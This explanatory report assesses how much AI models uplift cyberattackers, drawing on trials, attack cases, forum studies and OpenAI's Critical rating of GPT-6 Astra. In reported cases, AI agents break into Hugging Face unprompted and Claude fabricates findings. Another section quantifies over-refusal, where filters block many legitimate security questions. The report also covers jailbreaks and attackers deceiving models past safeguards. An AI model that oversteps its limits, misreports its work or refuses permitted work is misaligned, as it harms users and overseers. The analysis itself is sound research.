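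Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits within three months. Multiplying estimates of attackers' ability, willingness and likely damage gave an increase in damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When the participants estimated the total risk directly, it rose about three to five times. The two methods gave results of a similar size, but this agreement is weak support because only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and all of them had read an earlier version of the report. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, which Halstead and Righetti say looks conservative after Claude Mythos.

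These estimates would be difficult to check against total losses from cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts worldwide losses at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, but researchers could not detect it directly in such incomplete data.

### When defenders have the model too

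An attack-only test holds the defences constant. The practice target has the same flaws for every model, and nobody uses the new model to find and fix them before the attack, though defenders outside the test can.

A simple invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker finds any given flaw with probability a, and the defender with probability b. Of the flaws that the defender finds, users install a fix in time for a share d. On average, the attacker then has this many usable flaws:

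Usable flaws = 10 × a × (1 − b × d)

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Usable flaws if users install every fix in time | Usable flaws if they install 30% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 8.1 | 8.7 |

An attack-only test compares the first row with the last and shows about nine times as many usable flaws. If the defender improves as much as the attacker, an organisation that installs every fix in time ends up no worse off than before, while one that installs them slowly has almost seven times as many usable flaws. The test result is the same for both organisations, so it can't show the net effect.

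In the middle of the table, even the fast organisation is worse off for a while. Murphy and Stone describe a similar pattern in a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe. When both sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment is low and defenders benefit if it is high. At first, the two sides tend to find different flaws, but a thorough enough defender finds nearly all of them. If both sides use the same AI model, they may also find more of the same flaws, which would help defenders.

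*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue for repair and also finds that discovery and patching are separate bottlenecks. Security can change even when attack and defence improve by the same proportion, and the flaws that go unpatched longest can attract exceptionally many attacks.

AI may do less to speed up the last stage, when users install the patch. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took about 100 days to do so. They think it plausible that AI will favour attackers at first, then begin to favour defenders after about 6 to 12 months, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older software.

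Murphy and Stone are more pessimistic about "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software and have few security staff. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Some businesses without these protections may have reasonably judged that they were not worth attacking. Cheaper attacks weaken that judgement for the businesses that are slowest to patch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to use AI tools without standard ways of checking their quality, while attackers can use them without such checks.

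Tests with both attacking and defending agents are better evidence about the balance between attack and defence, but their results depend on what counts as a successful defence. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests could easily be too few to detect a real advantage for one side.

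The best real-world evidence is more encouraging, at least for large companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. These firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

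The lower share suggests that attackers did not take advantage of the extra disclosures, but it does not mean that there were fewer successful attacks, because the number exploited did not change. The firms also had a head start over most attackers, which a public release would not have given them. A small shop that runs their software is safer only once it has installed the updates.

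## Does the uplift show in real attacks?

Real attacks involve people with their own motives, victims with their own defences and real damage, but they have no control group. Investigators can establish that an attacker used a model, and sometimes how much of the work it did, but they can't observe what the same attacker would have achieved without it.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. An AI developer sees only what people do with its own models, and investigators catch careless attackers more easily than those who succeed quietly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the most notable operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says they "aren't typical misuse". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without any malicious user. That incident shows what agents can do, but not how much they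 help an attacker.

### Espionage by agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from surveying a target to attacking it. AI agents did most of the rest, including sorting through stolen data. In one example, the model worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results.

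Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This figure doesn't measure uplift, but it allows a rough estimate of how many more attacks each person could run. If an attack would take someone 100 hours by hand and the model does 90 hours of that work, the person needs only 10 hours per attack and can run ten times as many in the same time.

Errors reduce this gain. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and in November 2025 Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If checking takes another 10 hours, the person needs 20 hours per attack and the gain falls from tenfold to fivefold.

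The uplift is smaller still if the baseline is an attacker who already uses automated tools. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools, which can automate a lot of the work without a language model. If those tools alone would have cut the 100 hours to 40, the model only doubles the number of attacks. These hours are invented, but they show why a model could do 90% of the work and still provide much less than a tenfold uplift.

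A well-resourced state group could probably have attacked the same organisations without Claude by using more people or taking longer, so the case is evidence of throughput uplift for skilled attackers. Anthropic also said that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. This campaign doesn't show that, because the attackers were professionals who had built their own framework to direct the agents.

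Some security researchers doubted the account altogether. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card calls it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complains that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that could help other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refuses to believe that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than other people do.

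The missing indicators are a serious problem, because outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure without Anthropic's records. Tentler's objection is weaker, because Anthropic says the attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and half of the people with AI in RAND's trial met no refusals. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports another objection, that agents did not automate attacks much more effectively than hacking tools that had existed for decades. This objection is about the baseline, and it would matter even if all of Anthropic's figures were correct.

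### Six hundred devices with weak passwords

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, investigated a much less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group apparently seeking money. Its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks. The devices were in over 55 countries, and the attacker accessed them between 11 January and 18 February 2026, at a rate of about 15 a day.

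Amazon's evidence is unusually direct because the attacker left AI-generated plans, source code and notes on a publicly accessible server. Investigators could therefore read about the failures as well as the successes. The attacker had used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software.

The attacker got into the devices through weak passwords on login pages that were exposed to the internet and had no second login step. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit flaws in the devices' software. The attacker mostly failed against harder targets, and their notes record repeated failures, for instance because the victim had installed the latest updates. The AI's plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled to adapt when conditions differed from the plan and usually moved on to an easier victim.

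Amazon judges that a campaign of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That is doubtful for the first step, trying common passwords, because programs that do this automatically are much older than language models. The judgement is more convincing for the later steps. The attacker had a model write software to organise the settings stolen from hundreds of devices, then went further into some of the victims' networks and in confirmed cases took complete databases of login details. Without a model, someone with the same skills might have collected the 600 logins but not known what to do with them.

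How much damage followed is unclear. Amazon considers the activity consistent with preparation for ransomware but doesn't report any ransom demands.

### Larger claims in the second half of 2026

Anthropic's September report contains the most detailed cases published in the second half of the year. Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of their operations. The report gives many figures for what attackers did with AI but no comparable figures for what they would have done without it.

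In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records with people's political opinions. The attacker also built a service for looking up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. With Claude's help, they developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and it worked on at least four sites.

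Anthropic concludes from cases like this that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but it doesn't say what this hacktivist could do before using Claude. Anthropic also argues that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. If so, investigators can't tell from the attack that this person was unskilled. An experienced hacker might have broken into several of these sites without Claude, but a beginner would have been very unlikely to find a new flaw in WordPress.

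The amount of work the attacker did is better evidence of uplift. One person attacked 42 organisations, wrote specialised software and ran a search service with tens of millions of entries, which would ordinarily be a lot for a small team. The model also cost the attacker little or nothing, because the month-long campaign used credentials stolen from other customers.

In another case, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft had separately reported on part of the operation's method in July, which gives the account some outside corroboration. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious programs, and rebuilt them if so. Spies had long done this without AI, so the uplift is probably in speed. GPT-6 Astra evaded detection in only about half of Irregular's short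 tasks, but that is compatible with this case, since a group that can test its programs privately can keep trying.

In November 2025, Anthropic presented a mostly autonomous cyberattack campaign as the first of its kind. By September 2026, it reported that similar methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that AI carried out or coordinated attacks in most of the cyber operations it described. People still chose the targets, decided how to make money and reviewed the results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so the degree of autonomy is a poor guide to the harm. None of these cyber operations used Claude Fable or Mythos models, so they don't show how much Anthropic's most capable models would help attackers.

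Other organisations made similar claims in the autumn:

- Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the tools Google described were fast and succeeded on their own but left conspicuous traces.
- The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers findings from the security firm TrendAI in October. In December, Microsoft linked the same tool to a break-in at an internet provider, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The attacker accessed subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes.
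- The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.
- The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes a warning from CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency.

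Two security companies named CyberStrikeAI, which makes it more credible that attackers use it. The 13 minutes are harder to interpret, because the worms of 2017 also spread from machine to machine very quickly, with no language model and nobody directing each step. Four successes in five does not mean that AI-assisted attacks in Switzerland work 80% of the time, because victims are more likely to notice and investigate a successful attack than a failed one.

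### Who gains from these reports

AI developers and security companies hold most of the evidence, and they have an interest in how people interpret it. A frightening case can advertise a model's abilities, its developer's vigilance or a security firm's products, and it can influence regulation. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told a US senator alarmed by the November 2025 case that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies asking for them. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun's employer also had an interest.

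These interests give more reason to doubt the interpretations than the basic facts. A company has little reason to invent criminals who used its own product, since the admission is embarrassing and might expose it to legal claims. It has more freedom in deciding what counts as "tactical work" or as the first attack of its kind. Amazon's post recommends several of the company's security services, but its main finding is that strong passwords, a second login step and prompt software updates work well against this kind of attacker. The Swiss and Indian governments have less commercial interest, though governments may also want to justify budgets or new powers.

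### What criminals tell one another

Earlier company reports described smaller effects. In January 2025, Google's threat analysts found that attackers used its Gemini models mainly to speed up routine work, and OpenAI's threat reports described much the same through 2025. Researchers can check such findings without relying on the companies by studying criminals' own conversations.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied discussions of AI on underground forums. They selected 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to December 2025. They used software to group the threads by topic, and read and coded 3,203 of them. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and coded a sample of 575.

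The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed hacking. People who could already program used chatbots to write ordinary code and explain errors, much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Beginners got little from the models compared with ready-made scripts, which they could run without understanding. They found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. Chatbots sold for crime attracted excited discussion, but almost nobody described using one successfully. The clearest effects were in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals already relied on automation.

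Forum members' use of AI grew sharply from January 2026, when many began using Claude for coding. But Hughes and colleagues found that people still needed considerable expertise to produce anything useful. Many members announced an AI-assisted project and later complained that they couldn't make money from it. Using the same reasoning as a bottleneck analysis, the researchers concluded that technical skill had not been the main obstacle for these criminals. They also found that safeguards worked better than people often assume. After 2024, members complained that workarounds rarely lasted more than about a week.

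This is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots had turned large numbers of beginners into capable hackers by the middle of 2026. It is weaker evidence about skilled or secretive attackers, because the study covers forums that anyone can join, not closed groups or state hackers, and people with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had given criminals a major new capability, somebody would probably be selling tools or services based on it on the forums, and they found none. That argument is reasonable, but such a market may take months to develop, and their data end before GLM-5.3 gave attackers a more capable open-weight model.

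The forum study covers what many ordinary criminals talk about, while the company reports cover a few exceptional operations, so they contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. AI could leave most forum members about as capable as before while greatly increasing what a few dozen attackers can do. The sources do conflict over how far the new methods have spread. Anthropic assumes that any motivated attacker can use them, but Hughes and colleagues found few people doing so.

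### Why rising numbers don't settle it

Aggregate figures cover more attacks than case studies do. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers used, or probably used, AI. It had collected 289 by 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out part of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | Not given | – |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
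| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The database counts reports, and its editors warn that these show what people noticed and wrote up, not everything that happened. In simplified form:

Reported AI attacks = all attacks × share that use AI × share of those that someone recognises and publishes

Reports of attackers using AI can rise fivefold while the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks in each of two years. In the first year, attackers use AI in 10% of attacks and investigators report 2% of those cases, which gives 20 reports. In the second year, attackers use AI in 20% and investigators report 5%, which gives 100.

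If investigators had only published more cases of every kind, the total would have risen, but the share in which AI carried out part of the attack, shown in the table's last column, would have stayed the same. That share rose from zero to 45%, which suggests a real shift from using AI for advice to having it carry out attacks, though security firms may also prefer to publish the more dramatic cases. The quality of the evidence varies. The editors grade the use of AI as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, and 201 cases have only one independent publisher. They also class 25 attacks as ones the AI ran on its own, so whether Google's case was the first depends on what "fully automated" means.

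Anthropic's figures have similar problems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The score rates how worrying an account is, out of 100, by combining the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help and the possible harm. It doesn't measure how much better the attacker did with Claude.

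The 832 accounts were also not a random sample, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. However, they also saw more requests for help inside victims' networks. Most attackers still used the model for preparation. While 69% sought help developing tools, mainly malicious software, only 6.5% used it to move between machines within a network.

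The share of attacks that involve AI would not measure uplift, even if it were measured well. An attack can be linked to AI just because the criminals used a chatbot to translate a ransom note. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) publicised a figure that readers could easily misread as meaning that AI caused most ransomware attacks. If every ransomware group adopted AI for tasks it could already do, the share would reach 100%, but the number of victims might not change.

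Another possible indicator is the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first exploitation. A model that writes exploits should shorten it, but so could researchers publishing demonstration code sooner or defenders getting better at noticing early attacks. The study of Project Glasswing showed that a related statistic, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within a month, can fall just because companies disclose more vulnerabilities.

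Ransomware losses are also hard to interpret because they depend on how many victims pay, how good their backups are and whether the police have recently broken up a large gang.

To attribute a rise in attacks to AI, researchers would need to compare attackers or periods that are similar except for their access to a model. For example, when a developer bans a group, investigators could measure how much the group's attacks slow down compared with those of groups that still have access. If the group switches to another model and continues at the same speed, the developer learns that its own model added little marginal risk, but not how much the group gains from having any model at all.

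## When do developers and governments call the uplift serious?

Developers have to choose a new model's safeguards before attackers can use it, so they can't wait for evidence from real attacks. Some have therefore set capability thresholds, which describe in writing the abilities that would lead the company to add protections or hold the model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is especially informative because the company applied its highest cybersecurity level to a model in September 2026 and published much of the evidence. OpenAI took its criteria for choosing which risks to track partly from Meta's framework, and its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards are similar to those in Anthropic's policy.

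### What OpenAI's thresholds measure

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The NotPetya worm of 2017, which Halstead and Righetti estimate did about $10 billion of damage, would fall well short of that threshold. Ransomware attacks on small businesses would reach it only in enormous numbers.

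OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A "Critical" model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards even during development. The table compares the two cybersecurity thresholds with the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

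| Threshold | What the model can do | Who does the work | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | A person with the model | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Mainly the model | None |
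| Cybersecurity, Critical | Exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, without a person directing it | The model | None |

A hardened target is one whose owner has configured it to resist attack. Of the three thresholds, only the biological one describes uplift to a person, and a human uplift study could test it directly. The cybersecurity thresholds describe what the model can do, so evaluators can test them with agents alone.

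*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High cybersecurity threshold vague and objects that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording may cover this case, because it lists automation as just one way of removing a bottleneck. A model that let one skilled person attack ten times as many targets might count as High. But the framework doesn't specify how large the increase has to be, so even a precise result from a trial like RAND's would not settle the rating.

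OpenAI's rule for deciding which risks to track also uses 2021, before ChatGPT's release, as a fixed baseline. A risk must be "net new", meaning that the same attackers could not cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

OpenAI considers rivals' models at a later stage, when it decides how strong its safeguards have to be. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

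Requiring OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's is a weak condition by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attackers and the rival's stopped 30%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 35% and still meet the condition. The condition would be even easier to meet if the rival's model were open-weight, because its developer couldn't monitor or ban users. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and it raises the moving-baseline problem again. The model's rating would not change, because whether it meets the Critical conditions doesn't depend on how many competitors' models also meet them.

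### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

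A developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" uplift puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. RAND's trial could not rule out a sizeable uplift for novices either. After such a result, this developer would add safeguards, while one that waits for someone to demonstrate uplift would do nothing, even if the two agreed on the data and the threshold.

For Critical models, the 2025 framework's default was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused only some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for a future version of Astra, and OpenAI says new security requirements were in place by then. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether those requirements meet the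 Critical standard, which the 2025 text had left to be defined later.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the September decision still used the two conditions from 2025. Astra had to meet only one of them:

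- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out complete, novel attack strategies against hardened targets when somebody gives it only a high-level goal.

### A perfect score and its limits

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, the agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the developers' later fix, then tries to build an exploit. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is running code of the agent's choosing.

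The agent has five attempts at each vulnerability. If any attempt reaches the final stage, the agent gets full marks. Otherwise:

Score for a vulnerability = different signs of progress shown across the five attempts ÷ 16

The benchmark score is the average over the 41 vulnerabilities, and a perfect score doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded. An agent that built a complete exploit on just one of its five attempts at each vulnerability would also score 100%. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

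OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that to run its code. Recalling published vulnerabilities would help a real attacker against unpatched software, but it is poor evidence that the model can exploit an unfamiliar one.

The company therefore built a newer internal set from 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained the ability to run code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

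Both sets start with a vulnerability that someone else found, so even a score of 100% without contamination would not meet the first Critical condition, which requires the model to find zero-days. Sandbox Bench, another internal test, comes closer to testing for that. It has 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1.

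### Expert assessments and the word "many"

OpenAI also had experts test Astra on widely used, hardened software. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had access to source code, ordinary research tools, the web and up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of the model that work on parts of a task.

Astra produced a working exploit chain for a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several unknown vulnerabilities and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

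Irregular's results were less conclusive. Astra exploited several zero-days in the firm's tests but never broke into a fully hardened target. The results could differ because the groups gave the model different amounts of time and computing power, or because they defined "hardened" differently.

The public evidence therefore supports the Critical rating but doesn't quite prove that Astra meets the wording. The system card describes two successful expert-led attacks, whereas the first condition refers to "many" systems and to exploits of "all severity levels". OpenAI had to judge whether success against a major browser and an operating system would carry over to other targets. It was reasonable to infer that it would, since both are among the harder kinds of software to attack. A mistaken Critical rating would also mainly cause delay and inconvenience, while a mistaken High rating could have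 left a dangerous model with too little protection.

The evidence is less relevant to the second condition, which concerns a complete attack from a general goal. AISI's later test on Zero Energy is more relevant, although no defenders were responding to the model.

Neither condition requires a human uplift study, and OpenAI's cybersecurity evidence doesn't include one. Its biological assessment draws on earlier uplift studies of laboratory work, and the company says more of them might change its conclusion. Leaving out human studies for cybersecurity makes sense if the model can finish the attack alone, but the rating then can't show how many more people would become capable of serious attacks, or how much money they would need.

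When OpenAI designs safeguards, it examines three scenarios: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. Its public summary gives no figures for these reductions.

### From the tested model to the public one

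OpenAI's framework requires capability tests to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available scaffolding. The results estimate what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. Most people use a more restricted product, and its uplift is roughly:

Uplift with safeguards = share of attackers who get past them × uplift without safeguards

If the unrestricted model adds 60 percentage points to attackers' success rate and 5% of attackers get past the safeguards, the average uplift is 3 points. This assumes the other 95% get no help from the answers the safeguards allow.

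The average uplift can also change suddenly. If each attacker has to find their own way past the safeguards, the share who succeed may stay small. A published method that works for everyone could raise that share from 5% to 80%, and the average uplift from 3 points to 48. OpenAI's testers therefore concentrate on reusable jailbreaks, and the company has a team on call to deal with new ones.

Astra has several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers check conversations as they happen and can block an answer. The company can also restrict or ban an account when it sees a pattern of misuse. In a test of the model without the other layers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get past safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because OpenAI created the requests to defeat earlier models.

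Four outside organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These results suggest that casual misuse is less likely, but a skilled team with months to work might do better than the testers.

Another monitor looks for harmful actions that no user asked for, as in the Hugging Face incident. Constantin says it adds about 20% computing overhead. Such monitoring reduces accidents with the model, which measures of attackers' uplift do not cover.

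### The case for and against refusing

Refusals can discourage people who don't know how to continue without help. Refusals slowed some participants in RAND's trial, and members of the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained that workarounds soon stopped working. Even a temporary refusal is useful, because it slows the attacker and gives the provider another chance to notice the account.

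Safeguards against misuse also hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. A company's security tester may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a student may ask why an attack on a practice website failed. The model receives the same code and question whether or not the person has permission. Some attackers can switch to an open-weight model with no provider to stop them, while a hospital's security team may be limited to products the hospital has approved.

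Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because attackers are probably a small minority of users. Suppose that attackers send 1,000 of a million security questions, and that a filter blocks 90% of their questions and 2% of everyone else's. It blocks 900 malicious questions and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate questions for each malicious one. That could still be worthwhile if a single blocked question might have led to an attack on a power grid, but it would be hard to justify for questions that any textbook answers.

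OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. The safeguards can interrupt defensive security work, long-running agents and tasks that seem unrelated to security. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI uses a stricter setting that refuses most requests with both harmful and legitimate uses.

### Verified access

Developers can reduce this drawback by giving verified users a less restricted version. OpenAI's scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security. For Astra, OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to expand access in phases.

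The scheme changes what a person can get from the same model. OpenAI measured how often models completed security tasks with standard access and with Daybreak Blue, the access level for defenders.

| Task | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating demonstration exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Creating demonstration exploits | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
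| Simulated attacks to test defences | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra, the newer and more capable model, was slightly less useful than the older one for creating demonstration exploits with standard access. An uplift study of the public product could therefore find that Astra had made attackers no better off, even though it was considerably more capable without restrictions. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test.

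Verification confirms a person's identity but not their intent. An approved employee may misuse their access, and a thief may take over the account. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report used credentials stolen from other customers. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and still monitors verified users.

These schemes may also exclude people who have good reasons but little paperwork. A security company can easily document its work, while a self-taught student or a volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder. Lowering the requirements would help them but also make it easier for attackers to invent a plausible identity.

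OpenAI extended the approach in November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. The company trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets, and invites security teams to apply for access through Daybreak. Anthropic had similarly given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first. This gave defenders a head start but left outsiders dependent on Anthropic's choice of whom to trust.

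### What the law requires and what officials advise

Company thresholds are voluntary unless a law gives them force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The legal requirements and the company's thresholds don't cover exactly the same models. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for computing power. The two frameworks may also define catastrophic risk differently.

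A limit on training compute is easier to apply than a capability threshold because a developer can calculate the compute used without testing the model. But it is a poor proxy for uplift, because better scaffolding or a larger token budget can make the same model much more useful to an attacker without further training.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the potential uplift from their models. Such a rule would address a gap in the Astra decision, where the public received detailed capability scores but no estimate of how much different attackers would gain. The rule would need to specify the baseline, the kind of attacker and whether the safeguards were on. Otherwise, companies could report results that can't be compared, with one measuring an unrestricted model against a web search and another measuring its public chatbot against a rival's.

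Aguirre and colleagues also want evaluators to make studies of people using AI a standard part of cybersecurity assessments. If a model can complete attacks alone, regulators could instead accept a measurement of the skill, money and supervision an attack requires. They could then ask for these studies only where the model still depends on its user.

Developers currently decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. The company promised in August to work with government agencies on testing Astra. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. OpenAI would be subject to any resulting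 rules, but it would also benefit if they applied equally to competitors with weaker safeguards.

British officials have concentrated on what defenders should do. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, which is mainly throughput uplift. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

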